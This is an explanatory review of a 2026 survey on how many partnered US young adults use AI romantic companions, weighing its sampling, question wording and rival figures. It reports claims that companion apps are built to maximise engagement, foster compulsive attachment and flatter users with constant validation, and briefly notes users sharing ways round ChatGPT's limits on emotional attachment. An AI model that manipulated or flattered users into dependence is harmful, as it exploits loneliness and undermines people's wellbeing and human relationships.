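# The "Secret Soulmates" survey: how many young adults with partners use AI romantic companions, and how far the findings can be trusted

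## What the report is and what it found

*Secret Soulmates* is a survey report on young American adults who have a human partner and also use an AI chatbot as a simulated partner. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies published it on 19 May 2026. Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 1 in 7 (15%) said they often chat with an AI romantic companion, and about half of those regular users keep some or all of this use secret from their partners.

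### What an AI romantic companion is

An AI romantic companion is a chatbot that someone uses as a simulated romantic or sexual partner. Willoughby and colleagues define the term a little more widely, as AI systems "designed to simulate romantic, sexual, or emotional relationships with users". The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce, piece by piece, a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. The app's developer or the user supplies a written description of a character, including a name, a temperament and perhaps a shared history, and the model generates lines that character might plausibly speak. The model also receives each new message and whatever the app has stored from earlier conversations, so its replies come to fit the user's tastes.

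Many services also generate pictures of the invented person on request and offer a synthetic voice for "calls". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, distinguishes such products from ordinary assistants, whose sessions close after they answer a question, by their persistent character and continuing relationship with the user. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are well-known specialist apps. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, write that these apps usually have humanlike avatars and adjustable personality traits, and adapt to the user's preferences.

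People do not need a specialist app to have an AI romantic companion. ChatGPT was the most common platform among respondents to *Secret Soulmates*. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *My Boyfriend is AI*, an analysis of 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems accounted for 36.7% of the platforms that posters mentioned, and the companion app Replika for 1.6%. Replika's users have their own forum, which probably explains part of the gap. More posters had started the relationship unintentionally while using a chatbot for something else (10.2%) than had looked for an AI partner (6.5%).

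*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) gives an example of the drift. Vera (a pseudonym), a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts, began using AI in 2023 for tasks like working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was exchanging declarations of love with a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's general chatbot. People who do this often maintain the chatbot's character by hand. One member of the Reddit forum advises others to ask the chatbot for a detailed description of its style, save it, and paste it back in as a standing instruction whenever the tone changes.

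OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to simulate romance, so respondents who read the word "designed" in the survey's definition strictly would have left it out, but evidently many counted it. The word "emotional" broadens the category further, since many people confide in a chatbot with no thought of romance. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Every percentage that follows depends on how respondents distinguished a confidant from a companion.

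### Who wrote it, and why

The report has five authors. Brian Willoughby is a professor and associate director in BYU's School of Family Life and a fellow of the Wheatley Institute. Jason Carroll directs the Wheatley Institute's Marriage and Family Initiative. Willoughby and Carroll are also senior fellows of the Institute for Family Studies, so the two institutes named on the cover overlap. Michael Toscano directs the Family First Technology Initiative at the Institute for Family Studies and has been prominent in efforts to pass laws that make technology safer for children. Rebekah Hakala is a master's student at BYU, and Katrina Morris is an undergraduate there.

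The Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies both had a view of marriage before they had any data on chatbots. The Wheatley Institute's stated mission is to strengthen society through research that supports family, religion and constitutional government. The Institute for Family Studies aims to strengthen marriage and family life and improve children's welfare through research and public education.

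Organisations with a cause can still run sound surveys, and Willoughby and colleagues report at least one result, on satisfaction, that doesn't fit well with their own argument. But the organisations' cause is a reason to consider the numbers separately from the claims made about them. The two organisations published the report themselves, so no journal's referees reviewed its wording. The title on the cover states that AI companions "are starting to impact" real relationships, while the suggested citation and the press release that ran as Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* state that they "are impacting" them. Both versions assert an effect, although Willoughby and colleagues concede in the report that the direction of the link is unclear.

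The authors said they wanted data on companion use among people who already had a partner, because almost nobody had collected any. Willoughby, Carroll and Hakala had earlier written the Wheatley Institute's *Counterfeit Connections* with C. R. Dover. It appeared in February 2025 and covered US adults in general. According to Atwood's *Love Artificially* (2026), that work began with an exploratory national survey that Willoughby sent out in 2024 to see how many people were making romantic connections with chatbots.

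### The main results

The findings on relationship quality compare the most engaged users, who often both chat and role-play with an AI companion, to everyone else in the sample.

- 15% of partnered young adults said that they often chat with an AI romantic companion.
- About half of regular users hide some or all of their use from their partners.
- The most engaged users were more likely to report high satisfaction with their human relationship.
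- They were less likely to report a highly stable relationship.
- They were less likely to report high-quality communication with their partner.

Journalists have misreported some of these findings. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, opened its story on the day of release by saying that 1 in 7 partnered young adults had a "secret and frequent romantic attachment" to a chatbot, although only about half of that group hides anything. Atwood, in BYU's own magazine, reversed the fraction, writing that 15% of the people who reported romantic encounters with AI were in committed relationships. The 15% is a share of the people surveyed, all of whom were in committed relationships, so the survey cannot show what share of AI users have partners.

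### The "counterfeit" argument

Willoughby and colleagues use these results to argue that romance with a chatbot is "counterfeit", a fraudulent imitation of something valuable. Willoughby and Carroll had used the word before this survey, writing of a "counterfeit sense of belonging and connection" in Deseret News (2025) when they presented the earlier report.

The argument starts from marriage. Long-term relationships are associated with better health, well-being and finances, and the authors attribute many of these benefits to give and take, as two people work through their differences, support each other and set common goals. With a chatbot, only the human has anything at stake. The user decides what the conversation is about, how it goes and when it stops, and so gets the comfort of company without the work that the authors believe makes company good for people. Carroll says in the press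 release that such interactions "can never be genuinely relational", and cautions against using the words "partner" and "relationship" for them.

Willoughby and colleagues also call the user's sense of control "contrived", because developers make money by designing companions to nudge people towards longer use and compulsive attachment. In *Simulated Soulmates*, the Institute for Family Studies' summary for general readers, Willoughby, Carroll and Toscano explain the report's name by saying that these systems imitate the ultimate soulmate when they seek the user's approval and provide constant validation.

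The authors expect AI companions to cause problems in users' relationships. Someone who gets used to a companion that always agrees may start to demand the same of people, much as, in the authors' reading of the research, regular pornography use can create unrealistic expectations about sex. Users may also take complaints about a partner to the chatbot instead of to the partner, a pattern therapists call triangulation. The authors acknowledge that most of these assumptions are untested.

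The thesis about give and take has good support from outside the two institutes. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, measured chatbots against relationship researchers' standard for a close relationship, which is influence that is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting. People do talk to chatbots for hours a day and over many months. The main difference was that the influence is not mutual, because a chatbot can alter its user's moods and habits while the user can alter only what the chatbot writes next. And because a chatbot makes only superficial requests, the user never gets the benefits of negotiating with a partner or sacrificing for one. This is very close to Carroll's point.

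However, Smith and colleagues do not draw Carroll's conclusion from it. Their field's minimal test for a relationship is that each side's actions affect the other, and a person and a chatbot meet it. They also describe an experiment in which 15 minutes with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as an online chat with a human did. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) had language models code 5,504 posts from Reddit's companion forums and concluded that users treat these relationships as meaningful. Fewer than half the posts, though, were about the writer's own relationship with a bot. Willoughby likewise told Atwood that users typically know they are talking to code but still call the relationship real to them.

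Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "relationship" means. Carroll is right by definition if a relationship needs two parties who can each give something up for the other, but wrong by definition if mutual influence or a feeling of connection is enough. Neither definition settles whether an AI companion harms the user's relationship with their human partner, which is the question that matters for a survey of people with partners.

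The commercial claim is easier to check, and it is fairly well supported for specialist apps. The six apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their revenue depends directly on engagement. Microsoft judges its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns in a session, and Smith and colleagues report that the average rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. Muldoon and Parke make a charge similar to the institutes', writing in their subtitle that companions "exploit loneliness and commodify intimacy".

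It fits ChatGPT less well. The makers of general chatbots also want customers to come back, and Zachary Boyd, a BYU mathematician who advises the state of Utah on AI policy, told Atwood that even the most ethical companies feel commercial pressure to make their bots engaging. Yet members of the Reddit forum share instructions for getting round ChatGPT's limits on emotional attachment, which they would be unlikely to need if OpenAI were simply trying to foster it. One member described being rejected by an "AI husband" after a declaration of feelings. *Simulated Soulmates* therefore goes too far in asserting that a companion will "always tell the user what they want to hear", and the claim is probably weakest for ChatGPT, the platform that respondents used most.

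### Some survey vocabulary

Willoughby and colleagues found their respondents through existing panels at Qualtrics, a survey company. These are opt-in panels, pools of people who signed up to take online surveys and were not chosen at random. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains that pollsters often pay such recruits.

To build a probability-based panel, a pollster draws home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, and invites the people there to join. Nearly everyone then has a known chance of being invited, which gives the pollster grounds for generalising from the panel to the country. The method is imperfect because nobody knows how likely a given person is to accept, as the Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* points out. But it is more accurate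 than opt-in sampling. Pew ran the same questionnaire on three panels of each kind in 2021 and reported the result in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

The data in *Secret Soulmates* are also cross-sectional, meaning they capture each person at only one moment. Such data can show that two things go together, such as heavy use of a companion and doubts about a marriage, but not which came first. Researchers would have to go back to the same people later to find that out.

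Willoughby and colleagues report some of their relationship results as odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A 75% chance is odds of 3, and a 50% chance is odds of 1. Percentage changes in odds sound more dramatic than the changes in chance behind them. For instance, the odds of high satisfaction were 36% higher among the most engaged users. If half of the other people in a sample were highly satisfied, the most engaged users would have odds of 1.36, which is a chance of about 58%, or eight percentage points higher.

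How far the "1 in 7" figure can be trusted depends on who the 2,431 respondents were, whether they answered honestly, what they took "often" to mean, and whether surveys with better samples find a similar figure. The claims about secrecy and damage raise further questions about what users conceal, what they want from a companion when they already have a partner, how large the link with unstable relationships is, and whether chatbot use causes the instability or begins after it.

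## Who was surveyed and whether their answers can be trusted

### From the panel to the final sample

Qualtrics first screened the members of its opt-in panels against quotas, which are targets for the make-up of a sample. If the target is 52% women in a sample of 1,000, for example, the company stops admitting women once it has 520. Willoughby and colleagues set quotas for sex, race or ethnicity, and region (38% South, 24% West, 21% Midwest, 17% Northeast) so that the sample would resemble the country's population.

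People who passed the screening read a consent document describing the study and its question topics, and those who agreed went on to the questionnaire. Ethical research requires this step, but it also lets people leave if the subject bores or embarrasses them. The authors don't say how many left at this point.

The researchers used three checks to screen out unreliable answers. The questionnaire included attention checks, such as "If you are reading this, select strongly agree". Qualtrics supplied technical data to flag likely bots. The researchers also looked for straight-lining, which means picking the highest or lowest answer to question after question. They do not report how many people each check removed or when the survey ran. Statement's *Frustrated Young Couples Turn to AI Romantic Partners*, a news story about the report, credits its charts to a "2025 AI Companion Survey", which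 is weak evidence that the answers date from 2025.

The final sample of 2,431 people does not match the quotas very well. The bottom row of this table adds up the groups that had no quota of their own.

| | Quota | Final partnered sample |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 52% | 58.9% |
| White | 62% | 55.9% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 11.4% |
| Black | 10% | 9.3% |
| Any other race or ethnicity | 10% (what remains) | 23.5% |

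Some of the mismatch is probably harmless. The authors describe these figures as the make-up of their respondents "within romantic relationships", which suggests that the quotas applied to a larger survey that also included single people. Women tend to date slightly older men, so among people aged 18 to 30, more women than men should have a partner.

The bottom row is harder to explain. It combines the 4.5% of respondents who were Asian with the 19.0% in an "other" group, which covers people who are mixed-race, American Indian, Alaskan Native or Pacific Islander, or who wrote in their own answer. Dating habits can hardly have more than doubled these groups' share. Perhaps the screening and the main questionnaire asked about race differently, so some people who entered under the White or Hispanic quota later ticked "mixed" or "other". Careless ticking would have the same effect, and the published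 figures don't show how much either contributed.

The survey had no quotas for sexual orientation or religion. Among respondents, 15.1% described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual and 16.9% as bisexual. The combined 32% looks high for a national sample. Catholics (27.1%) outnumbered Protestants (13.8%) by about two to one, although the United States has more Protestants than Catholics. Many Protestants may be among the 42.2% who chose another affiliation, since plenty of American Christians don't call themselves "Protestant."

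### What quotas can and cannot fix

Quotas can keep a sample from being lopsided on the characteristics they cover. Pollsters usually correct any remaining imbalance by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. For example, a pollster could raise Hispanic respondents' share of the sample from 11.4% to 18% by giving each of them about 1.6 times the usual weight. Willoughby and colleagues don't describe any weighting.

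For sex, at least, this hardly matters. Men were about five percentage points more likely than women to report regular use, so restoring the quota's balance of men and women would raise the 15% by only about 0.3 points. (This is a rough calculation that the authors do not make.)

A more serious problem is that people who join survey panels may differ from other people of the same age, sex and race. According to Undark, polling companies recruit through advertisements on social media, in search engines and during video games. YouGov, one of the better-known opt-in pollsters, awards 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey and gives a $15 gift card for 25,000 points, so a member must complete 25 to 50 short surveys to earn the card. Some people treat this as a part-time job. People who spend so much time on a screen for so little money probably also try chatbots more than their peers do. If so,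 the survey overstates companion use, and quotas for sex, race or region would not correct it.

Some coverage has wrongly called the sample nationally representative. In their article for the Institute for Family Studies, the authors call it "a national U.S. sample", which means only that the respondents came from across the country.

### Insincere respondents

Quotas also depend on people telling the truth about themselves. Insincere respondents, whom the Pew Research Center calls "bogus respondents", answer surveys carelessly or falsely, often to collect the reward. A 2020 Pew study cited by Undark estimated that they made up 4% to 7% of people taking opt-in polls, compared with 1% in probability-based polls.

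False answers are a particular problem in opt-in surveys of young adults. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a February 2022 experiment in which opt-in respondents were asked whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero, but 12% of respondents who gave their age as under 30 said yes. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24% said yes, compared with 2% of those who did not.

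Many of the people giving these answers are probably neither young nor Hispanic, so the answers don't mean that those groups are unusually dishonest. Pew suspects that these people claim to belong to groups that researchers want, because a survey that screens them out pays them nothing. Some may also say yes to every question, including whether they are Hispanic.

Insincere answers inflate estimates of rare behaviours most, because the false yeses are added to very few true ones. Suppose 1% of people do something, and a survey of 1,000 includes 50 insincere respondents who tick yes or no at random. About 25 of them will say yes, as will nine or ten of the 950 honest respondents. The survey will report about 3.5%, more than three times the true rate. If half of all people did the same thing, the random answers would leave the result at about 50%.

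A poll by *The Economist* and YouGov in December 2023 probably had this problem. It reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The next month, Pew asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question in the same words, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed. YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, later told Undark that the survey team had relaxed its standards to get enough respondents under 30, and should have excluded about half of that group.

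The problem also affected more common opinions. In the same YouGov poll, 48% of adults under 30 opposed legal abortion in all or nearly all circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's poll. This is a concern for *Secret Soulmates* because everyone in its sample gave an age between 18 and 30. But regular use of an AI companion is surely more common than having a submarine licence, so the proportional error should be smaller.

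### How well the survey's checks work

It is doubtful that the survey's three checks removed most insincere respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew test of better-developed methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents, who took a roughly ten-minute survey in November 2024.

One method was to ask trap questions about things that almost nobody can have done. Of the full sample, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew invented, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that ceased to exist in 1920. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a rare class of icebreaker. Mercer counted anyone who said yes to at least one of these questions as insincere.

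The second method was a commercial prescreening service called Sentry. Before the survey starts, each person answers a few questions that test whether they agree with everything or fail to pay attention. Sentry also checks whether a written answer fits its question, and examines data about the person's device, location and browser. Pew let people who failed the screening take the survey anyway, so that Mercer could compare the results with and without them.

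The third was to ask for a name and address and look for the person in a national file of registered voters. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give these details, and Pew found a match for 73% of those who did.

Nobody can be certain which respondents were insincere, so Mercer used indirect signs of bad data. One was answering yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes/no questions. Another was how much the order of the answer options affected responses. Pew showed half the respondents the options in reverse order, which should make little difference to anyone who reads them. The last two columns of the table show the results on these measures, after each kind of screening, for respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29.

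| Screening | Share of full sample removed | Said yes to 10 or more questions (ages 18–29) | Average advantage of being listed first (ages 18–29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 11 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 2% or less | 4 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 4% | 6 points |
| Voter-file match | 64% | 25% | 15 points |

The trap questions and prescreening improved the data a good deal, but matching respondents to voter files made it worse, because the people who refused to give a name and address were mostly honest respondents who valued their privacy. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details.

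The checks in *Secret Soulmates* only partly resemble the more successful methods. Its attention check is a much weaker kind of trap. Respondents who follow its instruction to select "strongly agree" have shown only that they read that line, and they can still invent a partner. Others can pass without reading anything by choosing "strongly agree" every time. The check for straight-lining should remove people who do this throughout the survey, but not those who vary their answers a little. Mercer reports that earlier studies by Pew and others found that most insincere respondents are missed by checks for straight-lining and by many attention checks, which can also confuse honest people.

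The bot flags resemble the technical checks in prescreening, which accounted for few of the failures in Pew's test. Of the people who failed Sentry's checks, 70% had given a poor written answer and 47% had agreed too readily, while 10% had duplicate internet addresses, 7% showed signs of fraud and 1% triggered other technical warnings. Willoughby and colleagues mention no check on written answers. They also did not match respondents to voter files, though Mercer's evidence suggests that doing so would not have helped.

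Even weak checks may have changed the makeup of the sample. In Pew's test, the share of respondents flagged by trap questions was nine percentage points higher among men than women, and 22 points higher among Hispanic respondents than non-Hispanic White respondents. If the checks in *Secret Soulmates* had a similar effect, they would help explain why the survey fell short of its quotas for men and Hispanic people.

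Better screening would not have made the sample representative, however. Pew's opt-in respondents, after weighting but before any screening, split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, which Trump won. Removing insincere respondents with trap questions put Harris three points ahead, and prescreening put her six points ahead. Insincere respondents had tended to say they voted for Trump, perhaps because they were naming the winner, which hid a lean towards Harris among honest respondents.

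### How far insincere answers could move the 15%

A simple formula shows how much damage insincere respondents could do to the main result. Let *b* be the share of insincere respondents left in the sample after the checks. Then:

measured share = (1 − *b*) × true share + *b* × share of insincere respondents who answer "often"

Nobody knows *b* for this survey, so the 10% used here is only illustrative. It is also the share of 18- to 29-year-olds in Pew's unscreened sample who said yes to at least ten of the 15 questions. The question about companions had four possible answers, so people ticking at random would choose "often" a quarter of the time and contribute 2.5 points to the measured 15%. The other 12.5 points would come from the honest 90% of the sample, so the true share would be 12.5 ÷ 0.9, or 13.9%.

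So random answers would hardly change the result. But if half of the insincere respondents said "often", the true share would be 11.1%, and if they all did, it would be 5.6%. If *b* were 5% and all the insincere respondents said "often", the true share would be 10.5%.

Insincere answers could also make the survey's figure too low. If *b* were 10% and every insincere respondent said "never", the true share would be 16.7%. This is plausible because careless people tend to choose the first option in a list, and the authors describe their scale as running from "never" to "often", though they do not say how it appeared on the screen. But some insincere respondents claim every behaviour on offer, which would lead them to answer "often", and the submarine and Holocaust results suggest that this habit can be common among people who say they are under 30. The true figure is therefore more likely to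 be somewhat below 15% than above it, though it would take a lot of insincere people answering "often" for it to be as low as 5%.

These errors could easily exceed the margin of error that pollsters usually report. If Qualtrics had drawn the 2,431 people at random and all had answered honestly, chance alone would shift the 15% estimate by less than about 1.4 points 95% of the time. A random sample ten times larger would cut that margin to less than half a point, but a larger opt-in sample would probably include proportionally more insincere respondents, so the bias would not shrink.

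### The case for the survey

In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* (2024), the political scientist John Sides warned against dismissing all opt-in surveys after the Holocaust poll, noting that opt-in polls of the 2020 presidential election were more accurate than probability-based ones. Rivers told Undark that random sampling has lost much of its advantage now that a good response rate is about 2%. But elections are easier to poll than chatbot use, because pollsters can check their methods against past results. Sides also advises particular caution when a finding depends on young people answering truthfully about a controversial subject, as this survey's findings do.

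Cost is a better defence of using an opt-in panel. Sunshine Hillygus, a political scientist at Duke University, told Undark that a short opt-in poll can cost as little as $1 per response, and a high-quality random sample 50 to 500 times as much. At those rates, 2,431 responses from a random sample would cost between about $120,000 and $1.2 million. Even Pew's panel, which had about 10,000 members of all ages when Undark described it, probably included fewer than 2,431 people aged 18 to 30, with or without partners. An opt-in panel was a reasonable choice for a first look at a group that almost nobody had studied. It provided enough regular users, roughly 365 if the 15% figure is right, to ask about secrecy and motives as well as how often they used AI companions.

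The survey also let people answer in private, on a screen. Someone who hides sexual role-play with a chatbot from a partner might well hide it from a telephone interviewer too. Some respondents may have denied it even on a screen, which would make the true figure higher. Members of Pew Research Center's randomly recruited panel also answer online, so a survey can offer this privacy without recruiting respondents through an opt-in panel.

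## What counted as regular use, and who reported it

The 15% depends on how respondents understood one question, even if they all answered honestly. The question began "Have you ever chatted" and described a romantic AI companion "that acts like a committed romantic partner". Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and Willoughby and colleagues counted those who picked 4. In the report's summary, they replaced "often" with "regularly".

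"Secret Soulmates" doesn't give the labels for points 2 and 3. Its chart of how often companions replace human relationships uses "rarely" and "sometimes", so the chat question probably did too.

### How often is "often"?

The scale doesn't specify a number of days or weeks. The authors believe regular chatting means at least once a month, but they base this on other surveys, not on their own respondents' answers.

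Qualtrics, which ran the survey, advises its customers to be more specific. *Measuring behavioral frequency*, its guide to writing survey questions, warns that one person's "often" may not be another's. It recommends asking about a defined period, such as the past 30 days, and suggests words like "often" mainly for researchers who care more about people's impressions than about actual frequency.

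One argument for the vaguer scale is that few people count their conversations with a chatbot, so asking for an exact number may only produce a bad guess. Vague answers also carry information. *Examining the meaning of vague quantifiers in higher education* compared university students' vague and numerical answers and found that the two corresponded closely, although students seemed to adjust what they meant by "often".

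People who answered "often" therefore probably chat more, on average, than those who answered "rarely". But two people who both chat once a week could easily give different answers. Someone who thinks a married person shouldn't use an AI companion at all may consider once a week "often", while someone whose friends talk to their companions every night may not.

Reading "often" as monthly use is probably cautious. In the same team's earlier survey, people who chatted with romantic bots spent an average of about 50 minutes a week doing so, according to *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* (Dolan, 2025). A few very heavy users may account for much of that average, but people who say they chat often presumably do so more than once a month.

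The word "ever" is a bigger problem, because someone who chatted every night for two months and then lost interest could truthfully answer "often". For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young people who had begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Six of the romances had ended, four of them within three months. They recruited many participants through online communities, so these proportions may not be typical, but brief, intense use clearly happens.

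Some of that use may even have ended before the respondent met their human partner. Willoughby and colleagues describe the 15% as people with "ongoing" interactions, but the question as they print it isn't limited to the present or to the current relationship. In *Simulated Soulmates*, their article for the Institute for Family Studies, they wonder whether some people started using a companion before the relationship and never stopped. Most regular use probably overlaps with the relationship, since regular users went on to answer questions about what their partner knew. Still, the 15% probably includes some people who have stopped.

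The researchers have also used "regular" more loosely than this. They say their 2025 survey found that 1 in 4 people in their twenties reported "some regular engagement" with an AI romantic companion. But in Willoughby and Carroll's article on that survey for the Institute for Family Studies, the figures were 31% of young men and 23% of young women, and they included everyone who had ever chatted with one. The team did ask how often people had sexual conversations in terms of specific time periods, and 16% of AI users reported having them at least weekly. A similar question about chatting in the new survey would have removed most of the doubt about what "often" meant.

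*The Artificial Maintenance of Relationship Satisfaction* (Hakala, 2026), a master's thesis based on the same 2,431 people as *Secret Soulmates*, says that nearly one in four young adults "now engage" with these companions. That figure probably comes from the earlier 2025 survey and isn't directly comparable with the 15%, which measures something different.

### Which chatbots respondents had in mind

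The survey's definition covers systems *designed* to simulate a relationship, but its main question is about how the chatbot *acts*. If a woman uses prompts to make ChatGPT play her husband, that use fits the question but not the definition. The many respondents who counted ChatGPT as a romantic companion seem to have based their answers on how it acts.

That was probably the more sensible reading. Chen and Hiniker deliberately included people who had developed romantic feelings for general chatbots, who made up six of their 16 participants. Three used ChatGPT, the same number as used the specialist app Character.AI. A survey that counted only purpose-built companions would miss relationships like these.

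Willoughby and colleagues report that ChatGPT was the most used platform, that many people used it or other free services such as Gemini and Grok, and that many also used specialist software for romantic or sexual content. They don't publish the share of users on each platform. ChatGPT has so many users that it could rank first even if very few of them treated it as a partner. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most common use.

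One Reddit forum member wrote of being torn between a human boyfriend, whom the writer loved, and an AI companion called Cipher. Someone in that position would be the clearest "yes" in the survey. Writing romantic fiction with a chatbot, or flirting with it as a joke, is a less clear case. *Simulated Soulmates* acknowledges that some interactions may be only "flirty or mildly romantic", and the survey cannot separate these from an attachment like the one to Cipher.

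People who only confide in ChatGPT about a bad day should answer "never" when asked about a committed romantic partner, but the definition includes "emotional" relationships, and some may not make the distinction. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a study of chatbot users, 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with it. Both figures can be right, because someone can use a chatbot mainly for entertainment and still think of it as a friend, but the count depends heavily on how researchers ask.

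Far more people confide in AI than use purpose-built companions. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* describes a poll of 2,000 people by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, while 5% had used bots designed as friends or romantic partners. General assistants like ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten emotional uses, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*.

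A little confusion among people who confide in chatbots could therefore matter. If a third of the respondents to *Secret Soulmates* confided in chatbots without any romance, and one in ten of them answered "often" anyway, that would add about three percentage points to the result. Respondents who took "designed" literally, and so left out a ChatGPT boyfriend, would lower it. The first error seems more likely to have the larger effect because many more people could make it, but nobody has measured either.

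The answers are also probably more than eight months older than the report, so they describe earlier chatbots. Willoughby told Dolan in August 2025 that the team had already completed a more detailed national survey of young adults, which was probably this one. If use is rising, as Willoughby told Deseret News was "pretty clear", the 15% may be out of date as well as imprecise.

### What people did with their companions

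Chatting was the most common behaviour in the survey by a small margin. The table shows the share of partnered young adults who said they often did each of four things. The last column gives the rates for the two unmarried groups, dating and engaged, with the lower rate first.

| Often did this | All | Men | Women | Married | Dating and engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted with an AI companion | 15% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 17.3% | 10.5%, 13.3% |
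| Role-played romantically or sexually | 13% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 14.5% | 12.2%, 13.7% |
| Generated sexually explicit content | 11% | 13.8% | 9.8% | 12.7% | 10.6%, 11.4% |
| Masturbated while talking to a companion | 8% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 7.8%, 8.0% |

A further 11% used more than one companion. In the summary, Willoughby and colleagues write that this group "often" interacted with a variety of AI companions, but in the body of the report they write that it interacted with multiple companions "or AI platforms" and don't mention how often. The second description could include someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini but thinks of them as the same companion.

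The figure for sexual content is ambiguous too. The text refers to people who used AI *companions* to generate it, but the chart label mentions only AI. If the question was as broad as the label, the figure also includes people who use an image generator but have no AI companion.

The groups in the table overlap. "Secret Soulmates" reports that 9% of the sample often chatted and often role-played. By subtraction, about 6% often chatted but didn't often role-play, and about 4% often role-played but didn't often chat. In total, about 19% often did at least one of the two, a figure the paper doesn't give.

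Some of the 4% may have answered carelessly, since people usually role-play with a chatbot by chatting with it. But the chat question specified a *committed* partner, so someone who acts out scenes with a series of invented strangers could reasonably answer "never" to it and "often" to the role-play question. Even on the survey's own numbers, 15% is too low as a count of all frequent romantic or sexual use.

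### Men and women

Men were more likely than women to report every behaviour, but the size of the gap varied. They were about a third more likely to chat often with a companion, and about twice as likely to masturbate while doing so. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that women's use comes closer to men's because companions offer much more than sexual material. The table fits that explanation, although the gap for generating explicit content is not much wider than the gap for chatting.

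"Secret Soulmates" describes all four gaps as statistically significant at p < .001, meaning that if men and women behaved alike, chance would produce each gap in fewer than one random sample in a thousand. The published percentages support this for masturbation. For the other three, a standard test of the difference between two percentages gives weaker results: roughly 1 in 700 for chatting, 1 in 400 for sexual content and 1 in 80 for role-play. These figures are not in the report, which may have used men's and women's average scores on the whole four-point scale. That comparison could give a stronger result. A difference between the sexes is still likely in each case, but the evidence on role-play is weaker than the report implies.

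In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate for chatting would still be only about 15.4%.

### Married people

Married respondents reported the highest rate of every behaviour in the table. For chatting, the rate was 17.3% among married respondents, and 13.3% and 10.5% in the two unmarried groups. "Secret Soulmates" reports that the differences between married and dating people were statistically significant for every behaviour, while those between married and engaged people generally were not.

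Factors other than marriage could explain why married respondents reported more use. The percentages in the chart are not adjusted for age, and married respondents were probably older on average. They may also have differed in income, religion or parenthood. Insincere respondents could have widened the gap if those who claimed every behaviour also tended to claim a spouse. The word "ever" in the question is less of a problem for married people, because they have probably been with their partners longer and their use is more likely to have taken place during the relationship.

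Willoughby and colleagues don't report how many respondents were married, engaged or dating, so nobody outside the team can adjust the 15% to match the national mix. But if the rates within each group are right, the adjusted figure would still fall between 10.5% and 17.3%.

### People who had only experimented

The report's body and summary give different figures for how many other people had tried an AI companion. The body says "another third (34%)" had at least experimented with chatting, and another 27% with generating sexual content. The summary says "another 20% to 30%".

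The body's figure of 34% is above the summary's range, even though that range probably covers several behaviours at once, as does the summary's statement that 10% to 15% of partnered young adults have ongoing interactions. This difference changes the estimate of how many partnered young adults have ever chatted with a companion. Adding the 15% who are regular users gives 49% with the body's figure, but only 35% to 45% with the summary's range. Deseret News and Chen and Hiniker both repeat the summary's range.

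The word "experimented" may also be misleading. The 34% presumably includes everyone who chose point 2 or 3 on the scale. If point 3 was "sometimes", many of these people may be chatting with a companion now. Some may even do it every month, and the authors believe "often" means no more than that. If one in ten of the 34% chats as much as the people who answered "often", the share of regular users would be about 18%.

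## How the 15% compares with other surveys

Willoughby and colleagues compare their 15% with one outside figure. In a Gallup survey, 10% of Americans aged 18 to 28 said they had used an AI chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. They call their own result "slightly higher", though it is 50% higher. Whether the two results conflict depends on how similar the surveys are.

### What has to match

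Any comparison of figures like these depends on whom each pollster surveyed and how it recruited them, what behaviour it asked about, over what period, and how often someone had to do it to count.

The Gallup survey matches *Secret Soulmates* well on age and behaviour. It covered nearly 2,500 US adults and finished in October 2025, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*. Using a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend is roughly the same as using one that "acts like a committed romantic partner", the phrase in *Secret Soulmates*. But Gallup included single people, and neither Rogelberg nor Willoughby and colleagues explain how it recruited its sample.

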